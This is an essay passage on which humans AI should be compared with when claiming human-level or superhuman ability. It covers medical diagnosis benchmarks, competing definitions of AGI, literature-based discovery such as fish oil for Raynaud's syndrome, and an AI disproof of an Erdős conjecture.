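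If the AI is compared with one doctor across all the cases, the claim of superhuman performance is well supported. Testing specialists would probably not overturn it, because most of the cases would fall outside any one specialist's field. Suppose a specialist's field covers a tenth of the cases, and she solves 90% of those and 36% of the rest, the same share that the generalists with references solved. She would score about 41% overall, roughly half of the AI's 83%. But she would beat the AI within her own field, if the AI did equally well in every field. The benchmark has no data on whether real specialists outperform the AI in their own fields, so it can't show whether the AI matches a composite of specialists.

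A composite of specialists would also have an advantage no hospital has, because the examiner knows the diagnosis and can send each case to the right expert. Nori and colleagues publish the transcript of a case in which choosing that expert would have been difficult. A 63-year-old woman came in with breathlessness and swelling, and might well have been sent to a heart specialist. After three rounds of questions, the AI panel's leading candidates were lymphoma, an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease, and Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. A normal blood test made IgG4-related disease less likely. The panel then ordered a biopsy, which showed the cell pattern it had listed as proof of Erdheim-Chester disease. A specialist in such disorders might have recognised it sooner, but only if someone had first realised that she needed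 to see one.

This is the difference between the virtual best solver and a real selector. A generalist who solves few of these cases alone may still be good at choosing the right specialist, but the benchmark doesn't score referrals. Examiners could measure this skill by having each generalist name a specialty, passing the case to a doctor in that field, and scoring the final diagnosis.

### What is a hospital's score?

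In one sense, a hospital's score on the benchmark is already known. The cases come from the journal's series of Massachusetts General Hospital case records, and King and Nori write that the cases often took multiple specialists to solve. The journal publishes cases with a known diagnosis, so the doctors involved must together have diagnosed nearly all of them correctly. That would put the hospital's score close to 100%, well above the AI's.

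This score isn't fair either, because cases that nobody solved would have been unlikely to get into the series. The human panel's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. The hospital's doctors could also examine the patient in person and were not trying to get through as many cases as possible. A fair test would give a working team and the AI the same new cases, with the same information and a limit on costs, and would include patients whose diagnosis was still unknown at the start. Neither version of Microsoft's study did this. EconoTimes and Sizov both point out that the 2026 comparison did not include specialist teams.

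Microsoft plans a further study with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study should show whether the results carry over to real patients, but it won't show how the system compares with a team if each physician assesses the patient alone.

### Specialists in their own field

Direct comparisons with specialists are rare, even for narrow questions. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a review of research on the memory and thinking problems that can precede dementia, found 71 studies of AI diagnosis, only eight of which compared AI directly with physicians. The AI generally did as well as the physicians or better in those eight, but according to the review they are too few and too varied to generalise from. In one large study in the review,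 neurologists who used AI did about 26% better on a standard measure of how well a diagnosis separates people who have a condition from people who don't.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* comes much closer to the missing comparison. The researchers ran four language models on 40 rare diseases that affect bones, joints or muscles, and picked one model to represent them. Then 27 mid-career and 15 senior orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases independently, without a model's help. Later that day they went through the cases again with the chosen model's main diagnosis and five alternatives, and were warned that these might be wrong.

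Unlike Microsoft's studies, the first round compares a model with individual specialists in the relevant field. It may overstate the model's ability if the researchers chose the model for its score on those same 40 cases, since some of that score would be luck. The second round measures how a specialist performs with an AI assistant, though some of any improvement could come from seeing the case twice. Neither round tests a group of specialists who can talk to each other.

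The number of doctors matters as well as their specialty. *AgentClinic*, another interactive diagnosis test, gave the same instructions to three physicians and 11 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The physicians averaged 54% (±28.5 points), while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62.1% (±3.3). Eight of the 11 models scored within the physicians' margin. With only three physicians, replacing one could change whether the best model appears above or below "human level".

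### "Medical superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the 2026 result a step towards "medical superintelligence", and the company titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). His descriptions of the goal imply different comparators. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that people often take AGI to mean AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence to mean AI that goes far beyond it. In the same essay, he described medical superintelligence as providing accurate, affordable "expert-level diagnostics". An AI could be expert-level by matching a good specialist in each field, without being far better than any of them.

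A month later, Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry uses "superintelligence" for AI that could learn any unfamiliar task and outperform "all humans combined" at everything. He called this a very high bar and said he preferred a "humanist" version that stays on people's side. In a commentary, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) doubts his broader prediction that AI will soon reach human level on most professional tasks, and objects that the tasks he means are mostly routine computer work, like filling in spreadsheets.

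These descriptions all go beyond the benchmark results, which show only that the system is far better than a typical generalist at diagnosing difficult simulated cases. We can't tell whether it is "expert-level", because Microsoft hasn't compared it with specialists. The benchmark could never show that an AI is more accurate than all doctors combined, because it counts a diagnosis as correct only if it matches the one doctors published.

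## Is it a mistake to demand of AGI what no person can do?

No single doctor could have solved all the cases in Microsoft's benchmark, but nobody concludes from this that doctors aren't intelligent. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment article for *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that AI should be judged the same way. They say many people deny that AGI exists because they demand something of it that no human can do. They conclude that AGI is already here by reasonable standards.

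### Curie's number theory and Einstein's Mandarin

The argument starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. If "a human" means a top expert at each task, even Marie Curie fails, because she was not an expert in number theory despite winning Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Albert Einstein transformed physics but couldn't speak Mandarin, so he fails if it means someone who is competent at everything. Either way, the definition excludes essentially all humans. Yet humans are the clearest examples of general intelligence we know, so the definition must describe something other than general intelligence.

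The example of Curie counts against the expert composite, and that of Einstein against the broadly competent one. The reasoning is valid if humans have general intelligence, which Chen and colleagues openly assume. They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers the assumption that humans have general intelligence the important step. Chen and colleagues suppose that the computing pioneer Alan Turing would have shared it, but Easwaran isn't convinced.

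The Einstein example is weaker than the Curie one because it depends on how finely we divide the domains. Nobody is competent at everything if every language is a separate domain, but Einstein passes easily if language as a whole is one domain. About 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten broad abilities in the model used earlier, and a larger share of educated adults might get full marks on all ten parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' test. The argument therefore works against composites of specialised fields, but not against a mild composite of abilities that many people share.

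The argument also concerns only what general intelligence requires. A system that matched the best person in every field would surely be generally intelligent, but the argument shows that a system could fall well short of that and still qualify.

Chen and colleagues propose breadth and depth instead. Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing strongly in those domains. They don't say how much of each is enough, because they think any precise threshold would be arbitrary. Even without one, a person clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, despite its superhuman arithmetic.

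According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, general intelligence needn't be perfect, master every task, work like a human mind or exceed human ability. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, but we don't consider humans less intelligent because they can't.

Their evidence comes in three tiers. The first, which they call Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at the same university found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, a large language model (LLM), for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading models already reach the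 first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because so few people reach it. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen says in Johnson's article.

Hardly anyone can solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, so a system that reaches the expert tier is far ahead of a typical person in those fields. But a series of increasingly hard tests measures general ability well only if whoever passes the hard ones can also do the easy things, and we can't safely assume that of AI.

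### Names for five levels

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 post on the AI and rationality forum *LessWrong*, makes a similar argument. It complains of a sleight of hand in which people present AGI as a human-level milestone, then say it is far away because AI can't do things that almost no human can do either. It argues that a definition should include at least the average person, and proposes separate names for higher and lower levels.

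| Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason at an average human level, perhaps without long-term memory, perception or continued learning |
| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer |
| Weak ASI | Do everything that even the smartest humans can do |
| Strong ASI | Far exceed the best humans |

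The author thought in 2025 that baby AGI clearly existed and that weak AGI was almost here. In this scheme, the expert composite is still important, but as a standard for "superintelligence" (ASI). Genewein and colleagues require more than that for superintelligence.

Whether a model counts as weak or strong AGI also depends heavily on which abilities it lacks. A model that reasons like an expert but can't form lasting memories is weak AGI under these definitions, while Chen and colleagues would call it AGI without qualification. Strong AGI may be a higher bar than the author intends. If it means being at or above the median on each of ten abilities, about ten people in eleven would fail.

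### The things most people can't do

One commenter argues that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans, because the interesting things humanity does are the work of people with unusual abilities. The public also learned the term "AGI" from years of warnings about machines that could transform or destroy the world, and those warnings were not about a machine with a typical person's abilities. Similarly, a reader of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, suggests that peak human intelligence is a reasonable standard.

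This is a good reason to name a higher level, since AI that makes original scientific discoveries would matter to everyone, whether or not it resembles a typical person. But it doesn't justify requiring a top expert's skill in every field, because a few skills can have large effects. Curie changed physics and chemistry without being a number theorist. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines also depends on only one outstanding skill.

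The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives another example in his 2024 FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*. He imagines an AI that can take seed capital and found a company as skilfully as the best human chief executive who works remotely, and that anyone can run in millions of copies for ten cents an hour each. Such a system would transform the economy even if it were hopeless at organic chemistry. Because AI can be copied, it could also have large effects without being outstanding at anything, as a million cheap, competent bookkeepers would. To define AGI by its effects, we would have to specify those effects and list the skills that produce them.

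The commenter's appeal to history is less convincing. The post's author replies that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the scenario *AI 2027* attribute the gravest dangers to superintelligence, not to AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also appeal to history, but to argue against Chen and colleagues. They say that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that defining it by economically useful work changes its meaning. But Gubrud's 1997 definition, the first known, was already about industrial and military work.

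The two sides could settle the verbal question of whether to call the higher level "AGI" or "ASI" by using both terms carefully. Agreeing on definitions would not settle the factual question of how skilled an AI must be, and at what, before it can transform science or the economy.

### What a person could have learned

Curie could probably have become a number theorist, though she wasn't one. People can learn to do more than their present skills suggest, and Byrnes thinks "general" should refer to this ability to learn. For him, AGI means being able to work out how to do something one doesn't yet know how to do.

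In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes asks readers to imagine the mathematician John von Neumann as a young man, with 30 years to work, a cluster of computers and all the relevant scientific literature. Byrnes thinks he might be able to build a leading system for predicting how proteins fold, a robot that directs traffic, or a factory for new materials. Predicting how proteins fold has little in common with directing traffic, but working out what kind of system is needed and building it takes much the same ability in both cases.

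*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems play a game equally well but one needed a tenth of the practice, that one is more intelligent by this definition.

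We therefore have to separate what someone can do now from what they could do after training. Ana, the lawyer in the earlier example, scores 95 in law and 40 in mathematics. Suppose that if she had studied mathematics instead, she would have scored 90 in it but only 50 in law. She could have excelled at either, but not both. If it takes ten years to become an expert in a field and people forget nothing, someone who works for forty years can master four fields. Mastering all 414 patent classes in Jones's study would take 4,140 years, so even someone who could learn any one of them would never match the expert composite. To meet a standard based on learning, an AI would have to be able to become any of the experts, but it would not have to be all of them already.

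It still matters which person we have in mind. Von Neumann was a genius, and the LessWrong post objects that Byrnes demands a genius's ability to figure things out. Byrnes's more recent *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence* relies less on genius. He notes that ordinary people can learn to drive a car or use a computer mouse with a few hours of practice, whereas teaching an AI to do either has taken dozens of experts years of work.

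Another commenter on the post suggests calling a system AGI if it can do every computer task as well as the median human after a month's training. Without the training, the bar for chess would be near zero, because most people have never learned the rules. But this standard makes the human a composite, since one person would need nearly 42 years to train for 500 tasks. A version closer to the single-person standard would pick one task at random, give one person and one AI the same month of training, and compare the results. The post's author comes closer to this version by replying that the AI should get the same training as the human if it needs it.

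Chen and colleagues answer critics who say that AI needs far more examples than a child does. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess skill, but Chollet would reply that the faster learner is more intelligent. Whether "intelligence" should mean skill or speed of learning is partly a question of definition.

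The evidence on how well current AI learns has changed quickly. In an interview reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis said that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because it can look things up on the internet but doesn't learn from them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that the ARC-AGI-3 games would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. Leading models scored almost nothing when the games came out in March 2026, but did far better by November.

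But a game takes far less time to learn than a job, and a system could be good at learning one and bad at learning the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition like Chollet's may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

A reader of Leiter Reports gives another reason to treat an AI's gaps differently from a person's. AI has far more data, memory and computing power than any human, so the reader finds it unfair to excuse it from expertise in every field. Curie's ignorance of number theory is little evidence about her ability, because she never specialised in it. If a model has trained on most of the world's chemistry textbooks and still plans an experiment without a control, its mistake is stronger evidence about how well it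 learns. The reader would prefer to compare AI with a human who uses the same energy and space, but that would measure efficiency, and an inefficient system can still be very capable.

### One kind of brain behind every expert

Hassabis wants AGI to match the achievements of exceptional people. In an interview with CMSWire, he stressed that his definition includes the highest creativity of scientists and artists, so solving a mathematical conjecture isn't enough if the system can't come up with a groundbreaking one. In a podcast transcript, *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, he explains that the brain is the standard for AGI because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

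In a more recent post, Byrnes points out that the human brain has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah, and that many copies of this one design built the global economy from scratch. On this view, Curie and Einstein had the same kind of brain, and their different skills came largely from different lives. We should therefore compare an AI design with the human design, which has produced every expert. This is a better argument for a bar near the expert composite than the appeal to effects, because it explains why all the experts belong to a single standard.

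But an existence proof also supports a much lower bar, because a single ordinary brain proves that general intelligence is possible, and no brain has ever had all the experts' skills at once. The experts also needed more than a brain. People with much the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years without inventing calculus, which required writing, teachers and earlier mathematics. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* calls this collective capacity the foundation of human intelligence. Comparing an AI with everything the species has achieved therefore partly means comparing it with a civilisation.

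The comparison also has to treat both sides alike. If humanity can use a different brain for each field, AI should be able to use a different trained model for each field, including specialised ones like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. AI does much better on these terms than if one model has to do everything. Byrnes would object that engineers had to develop each specialised model separately, while people only had to study. This is a fair objection, but researchers can measure how much engineering a new task requires.

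Hassabis asks for a single system that is more consistent than humans are. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he says that AGI should behave robustly across all cognitive tasks, whereas current systems are very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. Curie and Einstein were uneven in the same way. One species has produced all the experts, which shows that a general design is possible, but not that every system with that design should be good at everything.

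The argument also depends on how much people's brains differ. If almost anyone could have become Einstein with the right education and enough time, it makes sense to speak of what "the human brain" can do. If only a few people with unusual brains could have, Hassabis's bar is what those few can do.

### Is anyone generally intelligent?

In a podcast covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. Everyone else in this debate assumes that human intelligence is general. LeCun's example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't remember enough possible sequences of moves.

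Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that, in theory, a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

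*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops his side of the argument. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an average educated person can do many different things. They respond that this person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. But even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is weak next to programs that aren't especially hard to write. In both cases, they argue, people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. If they are right, comparing AI with a single person and comparing it with a composite of experts involve the same mistake.

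LeCun is right that a brain can handle only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible tasks. Suppose a task has *n* yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^*n* possible combinations, and a rule gives an answer for each, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible rules. With only ten inputs, the number of rules has 309 digits. Most rules have no pattern, so the only way to follow one is to memorise the answer to every combination. With 60 inputs, that would mean memorising more than a billion billion answers.

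But hardly anyone wants to do the rest. The tasks people care about have patterns, which makes them learnable. Byrnes made the same distinction in 2022, writing that the "general" in AGI is like the one in "in general, Boston has nice weather", and doesn't mean "without exception". No system could be general in the universal sense, so that sense can't help us tell one system from another.

LeCun has since accepted that much of his dispute with Hassabis is semantic. According to Webull, he conceded that the brain can in theory compute anything, and objected mainly to treating "general" and "human-level" as synonyms. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a field. Researchers who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate humans and neglect useful abilities that people lack.

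They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. But this definition still requires choosing which humans to compare AI with, because "exceed humans" could refer to typical people or the best specialists. If it refers to the best specialists, the standard for each task is higher than under the expert composite. In another way the standard is easier to meet, because the AI only has to be able to learn each task, not master them all at once.

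Goldfeder and colleagues also make the testable prediction that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry will be worse at each than a specialised system, because it has to divide limited resources between them. Byrnes has a good answer to this in *Response to Blake Richards*. A generally intelligent AI that doesn't know how to fold proteins can download AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold doesn't exist, try to invent it. The specialised program may still do the folding, but the general system decides which program it needs.

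In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) agrees that human ability is specialised but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He is replying to researchers who argue that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few deep ideas to many problems. Kilov thinks most people would fail this test. In one experiment he describes, participants read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that converge on it. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people thought of it. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told participants to use the story, and all of them found the answer.

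Experts have trouble with new problems too. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly on heart cases, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. He argues that if we call such narrow skill intelligence, we should also accept that an AI made of millions of specialised modules could be generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues instead respond to human specialisation by giving up the word "general".

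Kilov's evidence shows that people often fail to apply a skill to a new problem straight away. This does little to weaken the argument from learning, because the neurologists might still have been able to retrain as heart specialists.

### Objections that would apply to any standard

Some responses to Chen and colleagues raise issues other than which human to compare AI with. Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, says that a big enough table of stored answers could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. He argues that when we judge other people, we rely on knowing that their answers come from a brain like ours. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already have a sufficient explanation for what a language model does, because we know it works by predicting text, but that we have no such alternative explanation for human thought.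 Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim that AGI is here to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing's time.

If Maudlin or Vannacci is right, even an AI that outperformed the expert composite might not be intelligent, so their objections don't favour one comparator over another. Both arguments have weaknesses. A table that covered every conversation would be larger than the visible universe, so a system of practical size that converses well must work some other way. Vannacci's argument would make human intelligence depend on our ignorance, but neuroscientists may one day explain in detail how the brain produces thought, and people would still be intelligent.

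### Does AI match one person, then?

Even if AGI needn't match a composite of experts, Chen and colleagues need separate evidence that current AI matches a person, especially in the domains where AI is weak. Their case for this is less convincing.

People who argue that AI is generally intelligent address its weaknesses one at a time. AI has no body, but Stephen Hawking was plainly intelligent even though he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. AI makes things up, but people have false memories. AI doesn't set its own goals, but neither would an oracle that only answered questions. AI learns slowly, but so do some chess masters. Each reply has some force, because a person can lack any one of these abilities and still be generally intelligent.

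Together, however, the replies use a different case to excuse each weakness. The result is also a composite, but it combines many people's weaknesses instead of their strengths. In the earlier example with three test-takers, the lowest marks in law, mathematics and chemistry were 50, 40 and 40, which average 43.3, but none of the three people averaged below 60. Hawking could not move freely, but he set his own goals and learned new physics for decades. An AI with all the excused weaknesses at once doesn't match him, and the oracle isn't a real person.

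Other critics object to specific points. At Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues begin with the tasks that humans can do, then dismiss the demand for motor skills as a human-centred bias. Another commenter observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their answers might be wrong, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people withheld judgment and models tended to answer confidently.

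Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long projects and depend on humans to set up and check their work. Some of their evidence, from early 2026, is now out of date. They play down AI solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős as mostly recombinations of existing techniques, but AI has since solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The best models now also answer nearly all the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, though they do less well when they have to be right every time.

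Physical work is a clearer weakness. Byrnes points out that a cheap robot can do laundry and make coffee when a person controls it remotely. The robot's body is therefore good enough, but it lacks an AI that can control it as well as a person can. Whether this counts against AGI depends on the definition, and most recent definitions leave out physical tasks.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) responds to Chen and colleagues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. *General intelligence*, an article on LessWrong, similarly distinguishes being general from being as capable as a human: a system could be able to think about a very wide range of things and still be weaker than a person. Chen and colleagues have a strong case that language models are general in this sense, but their title refers to human-level intelligence,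 which requires more.

Memory best shows the difference between being generally intelligent and matching a typical person. We don't deny that people with severe amnesia are intelligent, so GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories doesn't by itself refute the claim that it was generally intelligent. But a typical person in a new job remembers on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday, and GPT-5 fell short of that standard, however good it was at mathematics.

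## Is one system with every expert's skills equivalent to a team of experts?

The expert composite is one imaginary human with every expert's skills, so it would work differently from a team. It would never have to explain anything to a colleague, but it could do only one thing at a time, and nobody else would catch its mistakes.

The number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team does. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950. Most pairs don't need to talk, but someone has to work out which ones do. In the earlier project with a contract, a lemma and an experiment, the chemist has to tell the mathematician that an assumption doesn't hold in the laboratory, whereas a composite would know this while writing the lemma.

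Experts sometimes discover a link between their fields only because they happen to talk. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the mathematics educator describes how the number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula for the spacing of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. Dyson recognised the formula from work on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. Someone who knew both fields could have seen the link without the meeting.

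### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that useful links of this kind can go unnoticed in published research. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Some researchers had found that patients' blood tends to be thick, with platelets that clump easily. Others had found that fish oil thins blood and makes platelets less likely to clump. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson read both sets of articles and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had suggested before.

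Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* summarises the method he later developed with a colleague. The searcher picks two topics, A and C, that no article discusses together, and lists the terms, B, that appear in the titles of articles on both. If A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. Swanson found a similar link between magnesium and migraine. He was not a physician, so these discoveries required someone who had read both literatures, but not a top specialist's skill in either field.

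Researchers then tested the idea in a trial with 32 patients, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their fingers and timed the start of an attack. With fish oil, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

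Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, counted an early report of this trial as support for his approach. The trial does support it, but only modestly. If fish oil did nothing and six of those 20 patients were going to improve anyway, at least five of the six would end up in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time.

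The link is also much easier to see once someone has pointed it out. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that ranked all the topics indirectly linked to Raynaud's by how many connections they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. Testing every candidate down to fish oil in its own 32-patient trial would take 32,800 patients. A mind that holds all the facts still needs good judgement about which combinations to investigate.

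### Why had models made so few connections?

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast why language models, which had memorised much of what people have written, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice, for example, that a treatment for one symptom might work for another.

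Amodei replied that the models' skill was not yet high enough, though he thought they were close, especially in biology, where discoveries depend on knowing a lot of facts. He admitted he couldn't really explain why their enormous knowledge didn't already make up for this. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) recalls a more optimistic reply from 2023, that the models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but its author was less sure of this by 2025.

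Patel asked the question again in April 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. The writer Scott Alexander answered that people rarely make such connections either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps", but few notice that all three come from an old word for luck until someone tells them. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to check, so a thinker needs good rules of thumb for choosing among them, and some luck.

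Patel countered with the example of the archaeologist David Anthony, who noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for wheels and carts. Since those inventions are only about 6,000 years old, the languages probably had a common source, and genetic evidence later supported this. Alexander thought the discovery took a genius years of work and didn't follow automatically from knowing the words. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo added that developers hadn't trained models to look for connections and mostly hadn't built software to help them do so.

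The essay *LLM Daydreaming* suggests that models lack something like the human habit of letting the mind wander. It proposes a program that repeatedly picks two stored ideas at random, uses one model to look for a link and another to judge it, and saves the good results to combine with other ideas later. Because nearly all pairs produce nothing useful, this might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use.

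These explanations are compatible, and they all imply that breadth is of little use until a system can search it well. Patel also concluded that if general intelligence is what AI is missing, an AI that acquires it will immediately be able to use everything it has memorised, without first passing through a stage of being like one ordinary person. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

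### Number theory solves a geometry problem

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model made a connection of the kind Patel had asked for. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any fixed ε > 0, the count should stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI announced that its model had disproved this conjecture.

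Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain how the model disproved the conjecture in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. You can treat each grid point as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these numbers with ones from a sequence of increasingly large number systems. It then used existing theorems from algebraic number theory that limit how much certain measurements of these systems grow. The resulting arrangements of *n* points have more than *n*^(1+ε) pairs of points one unit apart, for a fixed positive ε. In a simplified version of the proof, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

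Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, says that to find the disproof, a human would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number systems, and know enough number theory to see that existing theorems could complete the proof. Only the last of these is knowledge of a distant field. Persistence mattered as much as breadth, because a person with both specialties could still have given up early or, like most people who worked on the problem, tried to prove the conjecture.

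Another contributor, Daniel Litt, is uncomfortable that specialisation may have kept mathematicians from finding good results like this one. Timothy Gowers thinks that AI is good at finding surprising connections because it has encyclopaedic knowledge and doesn't have to ration its time as people do. By September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) listed "spotting connections between distant fields" among the things AI systems were doing in mathematics.

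Patel accepted the unit distance result as an example of what he had asked for, and admitted that he was now moving the goalposts towards posing interesting problems and inventing new concepts. The result still differs from Swanson's discovery, because mathematicians had been asking Erdős's question for 80 years, while nobody had asked whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's. Litt notes that AI's best independent mathematics had come from working through lists of known problems. But AI has also started on questions closer to Swanson's. Genewein and colleagues mention systems in which several AI agents hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

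### What a team still adds

After the model disproved Erdős's conjecture, people with different specialties checked and improved the proof. Gowers, a leading mathematician, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. OpenAI asked Litt to check it because he knew the relevant theorems. Will Sawin then simplified the argument by using the factors of a single prime number where the model had used several primes. The model had combined the fields without help, but people who thought differently could still improve its proof.

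Human research has moved steadily towards teams. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, examined 19.9 million papers over five decades and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper nearly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.5. They found an equally strong trend in the social sciences, where teams wrote 17.5% of papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Equipment matters much less in those fields, so its expense is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the trend.

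Team papers also get more citations on average, and their lead has grown. Wuchty and colleagues report that teams now produce the exceptionally influential work even in some fields where solo authors used to produce it. Citations are an imperfect measure, since five authors have more friends and students to cite them than one does. The figures also don't show why people work together. An expert composite would remove the need for many teams if people form them mainly because nobody can learn everything, as Jones's burden of knowledge suggests, but not if they form them to get the work done sooner.

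Suppose the contract, the lemma and the experiment are unrelated and take a week each. Three specialists can finish them all in a week, but one composite working at human speed needs three weeks.

Teams also know things that nobody has written down. In the 2023 interview, while discussing the risk of biological attacks, Amodei said that some of the knowledge needed for laboratory work, such as how to tell why a procedure failed, isn't in any textbook. Other knowledge is local, as when a nurse knows that a patient skipped breakfast or a technician knows which freezer is unreliable. An imaginary human with the skills of the best nurse and the best technician still wouldn't know either fact without having been there. Swanson could find his hypothesis in a library, but testing it took a clinic, patients and several months.

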